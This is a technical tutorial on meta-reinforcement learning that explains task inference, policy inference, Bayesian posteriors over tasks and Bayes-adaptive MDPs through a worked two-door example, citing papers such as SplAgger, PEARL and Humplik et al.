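# Task inference and policy inference in meta-reinforcement learning: acting well when the task is unknown

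## The problem: acting in a task you have not been told

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent on many related problems instead of one, so that it can handle a new problem of the same kind after very little experience. Nobody tells the agent which problem it faces. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook in a new home. The robot has learned in training how kitchens generally work, but the pots may be in any cabinet, and it has to find them while making dinner.

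Meta-RL is attractive because it lets agents learn new tasks quickly. In the survey's toy problem, an agent must reach a goal at an unknown point on a circle around its starting position. A standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single goal, while a meta-trained agent needs a handful of episodes. However, training the agent beforehand takes much more data than standard training, and the agent may do badly on problems unlike the ones it trained on. Most of the meta-RL literature dates from after 2016, but the underlying decision problem is decades older and came to AI from operations research.

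### Tasks, policies and returns

A *task* is one Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $P_0(s)$ over initial states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the number of actions in an episode. At step $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It then receives the reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. Each episode starts from a new initial state drawn from $P_0$.

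"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that knowing the earlier states as well would not change the probabilities.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of an episode is its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP, and for that purpose a policy that looks only at the current state is enough. (With a finite horizon it must also look at the clock, since the best last move often differs from the best first one.)

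Meta-RL replaces the single MDP with a family of them and a *task distribution*, or prior, $p(M)$, which gives the probability of each task $M$ before the agent has seen anything. The tasks normally share their states and actions. In a typical set-up, such as that of *METTA* (2026), they may differ in transition dynamics, reward functions or goals. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game whose track varies in slipperiness. Each value of slipperiness changes the transition probabilities slightly and so defines a separate MDP, although the car, the controls and the object of the race stay the same. A driver who knows the value can adjust at once, but otherwise has to notice how the car behaves in the bends first.

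### The two-door example

A much smaller family of tasks is enough to show most of what matters, and every number in it can be calculated by hand. An agent stands before two doors and a sign. The good door is on the left in task A and on the right in task B.

| Action | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | +1 | −3 |
| Open the right door | −3 | +1 |
| Read the sign | 0; the sign shows "A" with probability 0.9, "B" with probability 0.1 | 0; the sign shows "B" with probability 0.9, "A" with probability 0.1 |

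The prior probability is 0.6 for task A and 0.4 for task B. The agent acts three times, without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and may repeat any action. Given the task, readings of the sign are independent. Opening a door reveals the task, because each door pays a different amount in each task.

Each task on its own is an ordinary MDP with four states: the start, "the sign showed A", "the sign showed B", and "the agent just opened a door". Reading the sign moves the agent into the state that matches what the sign shows. From any state, reading the sign leads to "the sign showed A" with probability 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B. Opening either door leads to the fourth state and gives the reward listed in the table. The two MDPs therefore have the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions.

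The two-door example is based on the tiger problem in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman. A tiger waits behind one door and a large reward behind the other. The agent can listen, at a small penalty, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Each time the agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random, so what the agent had learned about it no longer helps. In the two-door example, by contrast, the task never changes, so opening one door is enough to identify it.

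### Meta-training, meta-testing and the objective

*Meta-training* repeats a cycle many times: draw a task from the prior, let the agent act in it for the allotted time, then adjust the agent's parameters to raise its return. In their survey, Beck and colleagues call the adaptation within a single task the inner loop and the slow adjustment of parameters across tasks the outer loop. In *meta-testing*, the outer loop stops, and the agent faces tasks from the same prior with only the inner loop to adapt.

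What the inner loop has to work with is the *history*, which contains all the states, actions and rewards the agent has seen in the current task:

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, s_t).$$

If the agent gets several episodes in the same task, the history spans them all. The agent returns to an initial state when an episode ends, but the goal or the slipperiness stays the same, so what the agent has learned about it still holds. The survey calls the whole stay in one task a trial or a lifetime, whereas *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) draws a new task for every episode and calls the history the "context".

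The policy may now depend on the whole history, $\pi(a \mid h_t)$, and the meta-RL objective is its expected return over tasks from the prior:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{M} p(M)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, M\right],$$

where $N$ is the total number of actions the agent takes in the task. The policy that maximises $J$ is the *Bayes-optimal policy*.

Three simple policies show how the formula works in the two-door example. Opening the left door three times earns 3 in task A and −9 in task B, so its value is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-9) = -1.8$, even though the left door is more likely to be the good one. Reading the sign three times has value 0. An *informed policy*, which receives the task as an input, opens the good door every time and earns 3. The value of the Bayes-optimal policy, which does not receive the task, therefore lies between 0 and 3, and finding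 that policy takes some planning.

Because $J$ is an average over tasks, the best policy depends on the prior, and a large enough change to the 0.6 would make a different policy best. A Bayes-optimal agent can do very badly in a rare task if that raises its return enough in the common ones. Meta-RL methods seldom have $p(M)$ in explicit form, however. As the survey notes, they only need to sample from it, whereas classical Bayesian reinforcement learning requires the designer to specify it.

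The survey also allows for a variant in which the first $K$ episodes do not count towards the objective, which changes what is worth doing. If the first action in the two-door example did not count, the agent would not need the sign, because it could learn the task by opening a door. With $K = 0$, every mistake lowers the objective, so the agent has to weigh what it might learn against the reward it might lose. For this reason, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, report reward collected during adaptation as well as afterwards.

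A task can be "new" because it never came up in training, or because the agent has not been told which task it is in. Researchers often use the first kind to test generalisation. Humplik and colleagues train on 100 tasks and evaluate on 1,000 others, and *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes test tasks as disjoint from the training set. The two-door family has only two members, and an agent will have met both of them thousands of times before meta-testing starts, but it still does not know which one it is in. This uncertainty remains however long the training lasts, and it makes the problem different from ordinary reinforcement learning.

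### The task as a hidden state

The Markov property holds within any one task, but it fails for an agent that does not know the task. In the two-door example, suppose the agent has read the sign twice and the second reading was "A". Its current state is "the sign showed A", whatever the first reading was. If the first reading was also "A", a third will show "A" with probability 0.89. If the first was "B", the two readings cancel out and the probability is 0.58. The probabilities of what happens next can therefore differ even for the same state at the same step, so a policy that looks only at the state ignores information it needs.

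The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. After each action, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the resulting hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the model with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot's wheels slip and its sensors misidentify corridors as corners, so it must work out where it is from its past actions and observations.

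Humplik and colleagues turn the meta-RL problem into a POMDP explicitly. Its state is a pair $(M, s)$, the task together with the state inside that task. Nature draws $M$ from the prior at the start. From then on the second part of the pair moves as task $M$ prescribes and the first part stays where it is:

$$P\big((M', s') \mid (M, s), a\big) = \begin{cases} P_M(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } M' = M, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

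The agent sees $s$ at every step, and only the task is hidden. When a trial contains several episodes, the resets between them become ordinary transitions, and the whole trial is one long episode of the POMDP.

This problem is much simpler than a general POMDP because a meta-RL agent's actions never change the task. The office robot's position, by contrast, changes every time it moves, so its uncertainty about where it is can grow as well as shrink. The meta-RL agent must also be able to observe its rewards, which many treatments of POMDPs leave out of the observation. In the two-door example, opening a door leads to the same state in both tasks, so the agent can identify the task only from the reward.

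The POMDP view also scores all actions by expected return, whether they earn reward or gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action does some of both. Opening a door, for example, brings a reward or a penalty and also gives the agent information. Reading the sign earns no reward and uses up one of three moves, so it is worth doing only if it improves the moves that follow.

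Safety also depends on what the agent knows. Li and colleagues, who want an agent to avoid dangerous states while it is still adapting, observe that the same physical state can be more or less safe depending on which tasks are still probable given the evidence so far.

### Two routes to a policy

The theory of POMDPs allows an optimal policy to take either of two inputs. One is the full history. The other is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning a summary of the history that loses nothing needed for acting optimally. When the task is the only hidden part, the current state together with the *posterior over tasks*, $p(M \mid h_t)$, is such a summary. Bayes' rule gives this posterior, also called the belief, from the prior and the history. The survey by Beck and colleagues traces the main division among fast-adapting methods to this choice of input. (A further family, with the algorithm MAML as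 its best-known member, adapts by taking gradient steps on the policy's parameters in the new task. It usually needs several episodes of data before it can change course, which is too slow when every action counts.)

*Task inference* estimates the posterior over tasks and gives it, or a summary of it, to the policy. The agent of Humplik and colleagues has one module that turns the history into an approximate belief and another that chooses an action from the state and that belief. The designer of the training tasks usually knows where each goal is, so the first module can learn to predict this *privileged information*, which is a better training signal than reward. The information is then withheld at test time. The hope is to make the problem more like acting in a known task, which is easier. But identifying the task can take more work than acting well in it requires. Two kitchens may differ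 in a hundred ways, only three of which affect the cooking, and a network that learns to predict all hundred uses much of its capacity on differences that don't matter.

*Policy inference* learns a map from the history straight to a policy or an action, with reward as the only training signal. A typical agent, such as RL², is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It reads each state, action and reward as it arrives and outputs the next action. "Policy inference" is a descriptive label; the literature mostly says "black-box" or "end-to-end", and *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses both terms. The approach is simple because nobody has to decide what a description of the task should contain, but the network must learn what to remember purely from its effect on later reward. The 2023 paper probes this weakness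 with a grid world in which the goal is visible only at the first step of each episode. A task-inference loss trains the network directly to store the goal's position, whereas an end-to-end agent must learn to store it from returns that come many moves later.

The two routes differ more in their training signal than in their architecture. Both commonly use the same recurrent networks, and the survey says task inference could be classed as a subset of the black-box methods. Suppose the agent in the two-door example has just seen the sign show "A" twice. Under task inference, part of the network has learned to output a high probability for task A here, because training compared its output with the true task. Under policy inference, the network outputs a choice between the doors and the sign. It may hold something like that probability in its memory, but only if doing so helped it earn reward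 during training.

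## Computing the posterior over tasks from the history

In the two-door example, an agent that has read "A" on the sign twice should give task A a probability of 0.992. It can compute this number without training, from the prior, the history and the probabilities that define the two tasks. The same calculation works for any family of tasks whose probabilities are given explicitly.

The calculation uses one function per task, $P_M(r, s' \mid s, a)$, the joint probability of reward $r$ and next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ of task $M$. In the two-door tasks, each action gives a fixed reward, so the function equals the transition probability $P_M(s' \mid s, a)$ if $r$ is the reward for $a$ in task $M$, and zero otherwise. The joint form also covers tasks with random rewards.

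### From the history to the posterior

The derivation starts from the probability that a particular history would arise in task $M$. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first element times the probability of each later element given everything before it:

$$p(h_t \mid M) = p(s_0 \mid M)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} p(a_k \mid h_k, M)\; p(r_k, s_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k, M).$$

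This is true of any sequence. Inside a task, the Markov property simplifies the last factor:

$$p(r_k, s_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k, M) = P_M(r_k, s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

The agent, for its part, chooses its action from the history without seeing the task, so

$$p(a_k \mid h_k, M) = \pi(a_k \mid h_k).$$

(The task does influence which actions the agent ends up taking, but only through the states and rewards in the history.) Substituting both gives

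$$p(h_t \mid M) = \left[\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\right] \; p(s_0 \mid M)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P_M(r_k, s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

Bayes' rule turns the probability of the history given the task into the probability of the task given the history:

$$p(M \mid h_t) = \frac{p(M)\, p(h_t \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} p(M')\, p(h_t \mid M')}.$$

The bracket with the agent's action probabilities does not contain $M$. It therefore appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. (It cannot be zero, because the agent did take those actions.) What remains is

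$$p(M \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(M)\; p(s_0 \mid M) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P_M(r_k, s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k),$$

where "$\propto$" means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all tasks. In words, take the prior probability of each task, multiply it by the probability that the task gave to each thing that happened, and rescale so that the results add up to 1.

The factor $p(s_0 \mid M)$ matters only if some tasks are more likely than others to start in a particular state. For example, a robot cook that sees a gas stove when it starts has evidence about which kitchen it is in. When the agent gets several episodes in one task, each reset contributes another such factor.

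Suppose one agent always starts by reading the sign, and another picks among the three actions at random. Both read the sign, and it shows "A". For the first agent, the weights of the two tasks are $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ and $0.4 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. For the second, they are a third as large, 0.18 and 0.013. Task A gets 93.1% of the total in both cases, because the probability of choosing to read the sign cancels.

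### Two published forms of the product

Humplik and colleagues derive the same formula in their appendix, starting from the update for a single step. They cancel the policy in that update, then unroll it back to the prior. Their result has the initial-state factor and conditions everything else on the action, as above.

The version in Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *SplAgger*, looks different:

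$$P(M \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(M) \prod_{t} P(a_t, r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, M).$$

Here $\tau$ is the history, and the action sits to the left of the bar, among the things that count as evidence. Each factor splits into the probability of the action times $P_M(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. If the action's part is the same for every task, the two products differ only by a constant, and rescaling removes it. (The *SplAgger* product also has no initial-state factor, which is harmless when all tasks start alike.)

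Whether the action's part is the same for every task depends on what it is conditioned on. The proof in the appendix to *SplAgger* uses the Markov property to condition the whole factor, including the action, on the current state alone. But the Markov property describes the environment, and an agent with a memory can act on earlier events. Suppose an agent reads the sign twice and opens the left door only if both readings were "A", and it has just read "A" for the second time. Given only the current state, the probability that it opens the left door is 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B, because those are the probabilities that the first reading was "A". Multiplying by these numbers would count the first reading twice and raise the belief from 0.992 to 0.999 before the door opens. The choice of door adds no evidence, since the agent based it entirely on readings that are already in the product.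 The action's part of each factor must therefore be $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the policy given the full history, and then the two forms agree.

### Updating one step at a time

The product for $h_{t+1}$ is the product for $h_t$ with one more factor. Writing $b_t(M)$ for the belief $p(M \mid h_t)$, this gives

$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{P_M(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'} P_{M'}(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; b_t(M')}.$$

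The posterior after each observation becomes the prior for the next, so the agent can discard the old data. Li and colleagues use the same update for their safety-constrained agent, but each observation also includes the value of a safety constraint. This value can differ between tasks, so it provides further evidence about the task.

For the two doors, the update gives these beliefs:

| Readings so far | Weight of task A | Weight of task B | Probability of task A |
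|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "A" | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.931 |
| "B" | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.143 |
| "A", "A" | 0.486 | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| "A" and "B", in either order | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.6 |
| "B", "B" | 0.006 | 0.324 | 0.018 |

The sign is equally reliable in both tasks, but the prior favoured A, so the agent is more confident of task A after reading "A" (0.931) than of task B after reading "B" (0.857).

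With two tasks it is often quicker to work with odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The prior odds are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Each reading of "A" multiplies them by $0.9/0.1 = 9$ and each reading of "B" divides them by 9. After $n_A$ readings of "A" and $n_B$ of "B" the odds are

$$1.5 \times 9^{\,n_A - n_B},$$

so only the difference between the two counts matters. In practice programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of thousands of small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

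The same rule applies when the agent opens a door, but the factors are more extreme. If the agent opens the left door and receives +1, the factor is 1 for task A and 0 for task B, so the belief in task A jumps to 1. The probability of task B then stays at 0 whatever the agent observes later, because zero times anything is zero.

The agent may also update its belief in two steps, first on the next state and then on the reward. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) writes the update this way, with an intermediate belief that accounts for the next state but not the reward. If the agent opens a door on its first move, the intermediate belief is still 0.6, and only the reward changes it.

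The denominator of the update is the probability the agent gave to the observation before seeing it, so it also serves as a prediction. Before any reading, the agent expects the sign to show "A" with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. After one reading of "A", it expects another with probability 0.845. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) proves a general version of this for histories from any fixed policy, including one that depends on the past. The correct prediction of the next state or reward is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the belief. An agent with the exact posterior can therefore predict as well as is possible without knowing the task. It can also predict how its belief will change. Before the first reading, it expects its belief to move from 0.6 to 0.931 with probability 0.58 and to 0.143 with probability 0.42. The average of these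 two values, weighted by their probabilities, equals the starting belief of 0.6.

The update works just as well when the "tasks" are rival models that a learner has built. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) trains an ensemble of $N$ neural networks to predict what happens next in environments with continuous states. The belief is a list of $N$ probabilities that all start at $1/N$, and each new transition multiplies every entry by the probability that the corresponding network gave it. (The printed formula leaves out the division by the sum, without which the entries stop adding up to 1, though their ratios stay correct.)

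### The policy drops out but the actions stay

Because the action probabilities cancel, two agents with the same prior and the same history should hold the same belief, even if they choose actions differently. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis, 2013) requires that the policy assign nonzero probability to the observed data and that the prior not depend on the policy. The second condition would fail if an engineer installed a cautious policy in robots sent to dangerous buildings and a bold one in the rest, because a robot could then learn something about its building from its own policy.

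An agent can learn from a history that somebody else produced. Humplik and colleagues rely on this when they train a belief network on stored data from earlier policies.

Some policies still learn the task faster than others. The policy doesn't affect the posterior for a given history, but it largely determines which history the agent gets. In the two-door example, an agent that opens a door knows the task for certain after one move, while an agent that reads the sign three times is still not quite sure.

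The actions still matter even though their probabilities cancel, because every remaining factor is conditional on the action. A reward of +1 means task A after opening the left door and task B after opening the right one. Suppose the record omits the actions and shows only that the agent opened a door and received +1. The posterior then depends on the policy, because the probability of this record is $\pi(\text{left})$ in task A and $\pi(\text{right})$ in task B. The belief in task A stays at 0.6 if the agent was equally likely to open either door, and rises if it preferred the left one.

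Some methods delete the actions anyway. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers the task from states and rewards alone, so that it can also learn from demonstrations that do not record actions. The paper justifies this for goal-directed robot tasks in which a controller carries out high-level commands and the reward depends mainly on the outcome. Omitting the actions is reasonable if the arm's new position shows what the arm did, but it would fail with the two doors, where both actions lead to the same state.

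### The order of the transitions does not matter

Because the order of its factors doesn't change a product, the posterior depends on which transitions the agent has seen, not on when it saw them, as Beck and colleagues stress in *SplAgger*. Each transition is a complete record $(s, a, r, s')$ of one step, so one may shuffle whole transitions but not combine the reward of one with the action of another.

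In the example in the table above, what the sign shows does not depend on the state from which the agent reads it, so "A" then "B" contributes the same factors as "B" then "A". Both orders start and end with a belief of 0.6, but the belief after the first reading is 0.931 if the sign shows "A" and 0.143 if it shows "B". At that point, two agents that see the readings in different orders might well act differently.

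In principle, then, a network can ignore the order of past transitions and still support the best possible behaviour. Beck (2025), in *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, says so of the optimal policy, though some dependence on order turned out to help in training. (The policy still needs the current state and, with a finite horizon, the clock.)

PEARL, a task-inference method from 2019, approximates the posterior by multiplying one bell curve (a Gaussian) for each transition. If each curve were the posterior given that one transition, it would already include the prior, so the product of $N$ curves would include the prior $N$ times. Suppose an agent facing the two doors reads the sign ten times and sees five of each letter. The evidence cancels out, so the belief should stay at the prior of 0.6. Multiplying ten single-reading posteriors instead gives odds of $1.5^{10}$,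 or about 58 to 1, and a belief of 0.98. To correct this, each factor has to be the single-transition posterior times $p(M)^{1/N - 1}$ (You and Kurniawati). This correction depends on $N$, so the target for a network trained to output the factors changes as the history grows.

Beck and colleagues also found that the variance of PEARL's product of Gaussians can only fall with each new factor, whereas a true posterior can become less certain when the evidence conflicts, as it does when the sign shows "B" after "A".

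### Counting, when the transition probabilities are unknown

Both two-door tasks have known probabilities, and only which set applies is unknown. Often the probabilities themselves vary. Suppose a robot has to push open a sticking door, and each push works with probability $\theta$, which differs from building to building. Each value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is a separate task, so the sum over tasks becomes an integral.

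For a suitable prior the integral takes care of itself. A Beta distribution has a density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha - 1}(1 - \theta)^{\beta - 1}$, where the positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its shape. A push that works multiplies the density by $\theta$, and a push that fails multiplies it by $1 - \theta$. After $n$ successes and $m$ failures,

$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \theta^{\alpha + n - 1}(1 - \theta)^{\beta + m - 1},$$

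which is again a Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha + n$ and $\beta + m$. A prior whose posterior stays in the same family is called conjugate. Here it reduces the whole update to adding 1 to one of two numbers.

After $n$ successes and $m$ failures, the probability that the next push works is $(\alpha + n)/(\alpha + \beta + n + m)$. With the uniform prior, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, three successes and one failure give $4/6 = 0.67$. With $\alpha = \beta = 10$, the same four pushes give only $13/24 = 0.54$. The prior acts like $\alpha + \beta$ imaginary earlier pushes, so the same four real pushes change the robot's estimate less when it starts with twenty imaginary pushes than when it starts with two.

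When an action can lead to more than two states, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta. It has one parameter for each possible next state. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives the standard construction, with a separate Dirichlet prior for every pair of state and action. If $N_t(s, a, s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ has led to $s'$, the posterior parameters are

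$$\phi_t(s, a, s') = \phi_0(s, a, s') + N_t(s, a, s').$$

People with no better information commonly set every $\phi_0$ to 1. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) stores the belief as a single matrix of counts, initialized to the prior's parameters. As *Learning is planning* (2012) points out, counts are enough because the agent sees every state it passes through. The order of events in the history does not affect the belief because the counts do not record it.

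This convenience depends on an assumption that *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) calls parameter independence, which means that in the prior, the probabilities for one state and action are independent of those for another. The same paper notes that when there are many states but each action can lead to only a few of them, the agent may need many examples to recognise that most states are very unlikely to come next. With 1,000 states and every $\phi_0$ equal to 1, an agent that has seen an action lead to the same state 100 times out of 100 gives that state a probability of only $101/1100$, or about 9%.

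Independence is an even worse fit for most meta-RL problems, because the tasks in a family usually have something in common. On a slippery track, sliding in the first bend suggests that the other bends are slippery too, but an agent with a separate Dirichlet for each bend would have to slide in every one to learn this. Likewise, an agent in the two-door example that used independent priors for the sign and the doors could read the sign a thousand times and learn nothing about where to find the reward, because the sign is useful only if the agent's prior links it to the doors.

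You and Kurniawati keep the exact update but let the transitions share what they teach. Their system, GLiBRL, predicts the next state and the reward as a weighted sum of features, plus Gaussian noise. A neural network learns the features during meta-training, and the weights are what differs between tasks. Let $C$ be the matrix with one row of features per transition, $S'$ the matrix of next states, $W_0$ the prior mean of the weights, and $\Lambda_0$ a matrix that measures how firmly the prior holds to it. Then

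$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_0 + C^\top C, \qquad W_t = \Lambda_t^{-1}\left(C^\top S' + \Lambda_0 W_0\right).$$

Both $C^\top C$ and $C^\top S'$ are sums with one term per transition, so they serve the same role as the counts, and the order of the transitions doesn't matter. With a conjugate prior on the size of the noise, the designer doesn't have to specify it. The agent can store the inverse matrix and adjust it after each step, so the computation per update grows with the square of the number of features instead of the cube. The posterior is exact for this linear model, but how well the model fits the real task depends on the features.

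### What has to be true

Each step of the derivation used a fact about the problem, and each fact can fail.

| Assumption | Where the derivation uses it | A change to the two-door example that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior is right | Bayes' rule starts from $p(M)$ | Task A comes up 30% of the time, not 60% |
| The model of each task is right | Every factor $P_M$ | The sign is correct 70% of the time, not 90% |
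| The task is fixed | The same $M$ appears in every factor | The good door changes sides between moves |
| The agent observes the full state | The Markov step | The sign has a hidden battery and misreads more often as it runs down |
| Whoever chose the actions did not know the task | The cancellation of the policy | The history comes from an informed policy |

The last assumption is the easiest to overlook, because it always holds when an agent acts on its own history but can fail when it learns from someone else's. Suppose a record shows only that an informed policy opened the left door, with the reward missing. The formula leaves the belief at 0.6, but anyone who knows that the policy was informed can conclude that the task is A. The action's probability depends on the task here, so it has to stay in the product. The form in *SplAgger*, with the action inside each factor, is then correct,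 provided that the informed policy looks only at the current state.

The claim that the order of transitions does not matter also depends on the state being fully observed. When Beck and colleagues hid the state in a small grid game, a model that ignored the order could no longer learn the right way to search.

Even when every assumption holds, the sum over tasks may have too many terms to compute. The two-door example has only two, but a simulated walker benchmark in *SplAgger* has tasks that differ in 65 physical coefficients, such as body mass and friction. Allowing just ten values for each would give $10^{65}$ tasks. Humplik and colleagues add that the calculation requires detailed knowledge of the probabilities in every task. A designer who has only a simulator can sample from these probabilities without being able to write them down.

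## Why the best action depends on the posterior, and how to plan with it

In the two-door example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.6 in task A. Reading the sign first earns 1.6 on average over three moves, while acting on the likelier task and opening the left door earns 1.4. Reading the sign is better here even though an agent that already knew the task would gain nothing from it. To find such plans, the agent has to treat its belief as part of the state and work out how each action might change that belief.

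### The state and the belief are enough

To prove that the current state $s_t$ and the belief $b_t$ are a sufficient statistic, we must show that the history affects the future only through them.

Take any history $h_t$ that ends in $s_t$ and gives the belief $b_t$. The agent's own choice of action is no evidence about the task, so $p(M \mid h_t, a_t) = b_t(M)$. The probability of what happens next is therefore

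$$p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_M b_t(M)\, P_M(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $s_t$ and $b_t$, and so does the expected reward, $\sum_M b_t(M) R_M(s_t, a_t)$. The same is true of the next belief, because the one-step update computes $b_{t+1}$ from only $b_t$, $s_t$, $a_t$, $r_t$ and $s_{t+1}$.

It remains to show that the best action has the same property. Let $V_n(h)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get from $n$ further actions after history $h$. With no actions left, $V_0 = 0$ for every history. Now suppose that $V_{n-1}$ depends only on the last state and the belief. Then

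$$V_n(h_t) = \max_a \left[\sum_M b_t(M) R_M(s_t, a) + \gamma \sum_{r, s'} p(r, s' \mid h_t, a)\, V_{n-1}(s', b')\right],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief. Everything in the bracket depends on $s_t$, $b_t$ and $a$, so $V_n$ and the action that attains the maximum depend only on $s_t$ and $b_t$ too. By induction this is true for every $n$. (With an endless horizon and $\gamma < 1$, rewards far in the future count for almost nothing, and the result carries over in the limit.) Humplik and colleagues prove the same thing by rewriting the meta-RL objective in terms of the posterior expected reward and then showing that the pair $(s_t, b_t)$ is Markov.

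Suppose one agent has read "A" once and another has read "A", "B" and "A". Both are in the state "the sign showed A" with a belief of 0.931. If they have the same number of moves left, the same action is best for both, and the longer history gives the second agent no advantage. Sometimes an agent doesn't need the full posterior, and a coarser summary is enough.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Since the pair $(s, b)$ is Markov, it can serve as the state of a new MDP. The pair is called a *hyperstate*, and the new MDP is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, or BAMDP. It has the same actions as the original tasks. Its reward and transition functions are averages over the belief:

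$$R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, R_M(s, a),$$

$$P^+(s', b' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_r \left[\sum_M b(M)\, P_M(r, s' \mid s, a)\right] \mathbb{1}\big[b' = U(b, s, a, r, s')\big].$$

Here $U$ is the Bayesian update, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the reward and the next state are random, and once they are fixed, $U$ determines the next belief.

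The optimal value of a hyperstate satisfies a Bellman equation, the usual recursive equation of planning, in which the value now is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted later value:

$$V^*(s, b) = \max_a \left[R^+(s, b, a) + \gamma \sum_{r, s'} \sum_M b(M)\, P_M(r, s' \mid s, a)\; V^*\big(s', U(b, s, a, r, s')\big)\right].$$

The agent doesn't know which task it is in, but it knows every quantity in this equation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) points out that the agent can therefore solve the BAMDP in principle, and that the solution is the best it can do given its prior. However, the BAMDP is larger than the original MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) adds that a Bayes-optimal policy depends on history in the original MDP but is Markov in the BAMDP, so backward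 induction can find it.

Many statements of the equation are simpler because they assume the reward function is known. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sums over next states only. That version would fail when the agent opens one of the two doors, since only the reward then reveals the task. The survey by Beck and colleagues specifies that the belief update uses the reward the agent actually receives, rather than the expected reward $R^+$. At a belief of 0.6, $R^+$ for opening the left door is −0.6, but the agent receives either +1 or −3.

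When the transition probabilities themselves are unknown and the prior is a Dirichlet, the belief is a table of counts $\phi$, and the BAMDP is easy to write down. Action $a$ leads from $(s, \phi)$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\frac{\phi(s, a, s')}{\sum_{s''} \phi(s, a, s'')},$$

and the count for that transition then goes up by 1. The counts in the fraction have to be the ones from before the move. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) prints the updated counts there, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1. With two possible next states and one count each, both would get 2/3.

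Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit the idea to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba on adaptive control. That paper paired the physical state with an "information pattern" that summarises the past, and applied dynamic programming to the pairs. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* developed the theory for Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. For the modern form and its name, researchers usually cite *Optimal learning*, Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on procedures for computing such policies.

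### Solving the two-door example

In the two-door example, rewards and transitions do not depend on the current state, so the value of a hyperstate depends only on the belief $b$ in task A and the number of moves left. Backward induction starts from the last move.

With one move left, opening the left door has an expected reward of $b \times 1 + (1 - b) \times (-3) = 4b - 3$, opening the right door has $1 - 4b$, and reading the sign has 0. When $b$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, both doors have a negative expected reward, so the agent should read the sign, even though it has no moves left to use what it learns.

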